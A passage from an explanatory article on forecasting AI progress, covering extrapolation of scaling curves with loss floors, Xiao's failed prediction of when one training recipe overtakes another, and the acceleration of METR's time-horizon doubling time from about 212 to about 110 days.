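In the example, the line gives a loss of 1.99 at 10^22 operations, while the curve with a floor gives 2.15, a difference of about 7%. With E = 1.74 and α = 0.16, a developer who needed a loss of 1.99 would have to use about 20 times as much compute, or 2 × 10^23 operations. The line's forecast for 10^23 operations is about equal to the fitted floor, so no amount of compute would reach it.

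The factor is large for two reasons. First, only 0.41 of the 2.15 nats at 10^22 operations lie above the floor, so a 1% drop in the loss is a 5% drop in this excess. Second, the exponent is only 0.16, so the ratio of the old excess to the new one is raised to the power 1/0.16, or about 6, and the 5% drop takes 39% more compute. At 10^23 operations, where the excess is smaller, a 1% drop in the loss takes 58% more compute.

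The three curves differ by only 0.10 nats at 10^22 operations, but their estimates of the compute needed to reach a loss of 2.00, shown in the last column of the table of floors, differ by a factor of nearly 100. A developer can therefore predict the loss at a given compute budget fairly well and still have a very poor idea of how much compute a target loss will require.

### Predicting when one method overtakes another

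Developers also extend fitted curves to compare methods, which is harder than predicting one model's loss. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, compared a standard recipe for training language models with one that changed the feed-forward layers, quadrupled the weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) and rescaled the gradients that guide training. The modified recipe was better for small models but worse for large ones.

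Xiao tested whether he could have predicted the reversal. For each recipe, he fitted a power law with a floor to five models that used up to 40 exaflops of compute (one exaflop here is 10^18 operations). The modified recipe departed from its curve at about 300 exaflops, so a tenfold extrapolation failed. The standard recipe departed from its curve at about 1,000 exaflops, so a thirtyfold one failed. The fitted curves crossed between 4,000 and 5,000 exaflops, but the real crossover came between 200 and 300, so the forecast was too high by a factor of at least 13.

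Both curves followed the general trend of the losses, so they might have been good enough for a rough forecast of either recipe. Predicting a crossover takes much more precision because it depends on the small difference between two curves. If one method's loss is 1% lower at the largest pilot but the other's exponent is larger by 0.002, straight log-log lines cross at e^(0.01/0.002), or about 150 times that pilot's compute. If the exponents differ by 0.004, they cross at only about 12 times. Five pilots within one tenfold range can't distinguish these cases, since the smallest difference they can detect under Kirkley's formula is about 0.010.

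Xiao's other experiments show how a bend can arise from settings that look harmless. He compared a constant learning rate with one that shrank as models grew wider. The two gave nearly identical losses up to a width of 1,024, but beyond that the constant rate did increasingly worse. At a width of 3,072, training with the constant rate became unstable and the loss jumped above the trend. A standard fix removed the jump, but the constant rate still gave higher losses, so a smooth curve is not enough to show that the learning rate is right.

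Xiao could explain those results but not the crossover between the two recipes. He also notes that it is still unclear why OpenAI's much longer extrapolations for GPT-4 were accurate. Including a floor in the formula was evidently not enough, because Xiao's curves had one too. The lesson is to test competing methods at several increasing scales and to treat a crossover predicted far beyond the pilot runs as a guess.

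### Flattening against size, speeding up over time

A forecast against scale assumes fixed data, algorithms and post-training, but over the years changes in all three can move the whole curve. For a score on a semi-log plot, the yearly gain is roughly

(points per tenfold increase in scale) × (tenfold increases per year) + (points per year at a fixed scale)

Progress can speed up even when the return to scale falls. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, compute grows tenfold every two years, and better methods add 2 points a year. The score then rises by 7 points a year. If the curve flattens to 5 points per tenfold increase but better methods start adding 6 points a year, the score rises by 8.5 points a year.

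A trend may be steady when plotted over time even though it is flattening when plotted against scale. The steady trend may end if developers can no longer increase compute as quickly or improve their methods as much.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known trend over time, and it has bent upwards. The trend tracks a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks lasting from a second to about 30 hours, then ran 13 AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

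They then plotted the logarithms of the horizons against release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on that plot means a constant doubling time, which they estimated at 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is roughly half the earlier estimate and far outside that estimate's interval. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

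A line drawn in March 2025, starting from 59 minutes and doubling every 212 days, would have predicted a horizon of about 7 hours after 20 months. That forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four. The ends of the published interval for the doubling time give 5.4 and 11.6 hours.

The two figures come from different tasks, so that factor is approximate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Even if 27 hours is too high by that much, the corrected value, about 12 hours, would still be slightly above the top of the predicted range.

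Another objection is that equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI models barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could make progress look too fast while models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range. It doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

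The faster trend was visible from the start, but only in a small part of the data. The table shows the successive estimates, including those from the revised paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and from an update by METR (2026) that added longer tasks.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days |
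| Original paper, March 2025 | 2024 only | 104 days |
| Revised paper | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days |
| Revised paper | 2024 only | 143 days |
| Update, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 197 days |
| Update, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Report, November 2026 | Recent models | about 110 days |

The 2024-only figure in the original paper turned out to be very close to the later rate. Kwa and colleagues had good reason not to rely on it, since it came from a handful of models and changed from 104 to 143 days in the revision. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025, and judged progress only somewhat faster than before. With so few models, nobody could reliably tell a change in the trend from a run of good releases.

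Forecasters who allowed for some acceleration still tended to guess too low. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and that she raised her own forecast to 24. A few weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Few of the tasks were still hard enough to measure the model, so the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and that estimate alone was not enough to determine how fast the trend had become.

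The published interval of 171 to 249 days was too narrow for the same reason as the interval around a log-log line. It accounted for the choice of tasks and the variation between runs, but not for the possibility that the doubling time would change. Kwa and colleagues say in the revised paper that most of their uncertainty came from future changes to the trend and from whether the tasks resemble real work. They expected that training models to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would more likely speed the trend up, while limits on compute could slow it down.

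They also used the line to predict that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the forecast instead starts from 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives September 2027, and the old doubling time of 212 days gives about the end of May 2028. Even the slower rate gives a date before the original range because the starting point is so much higher.
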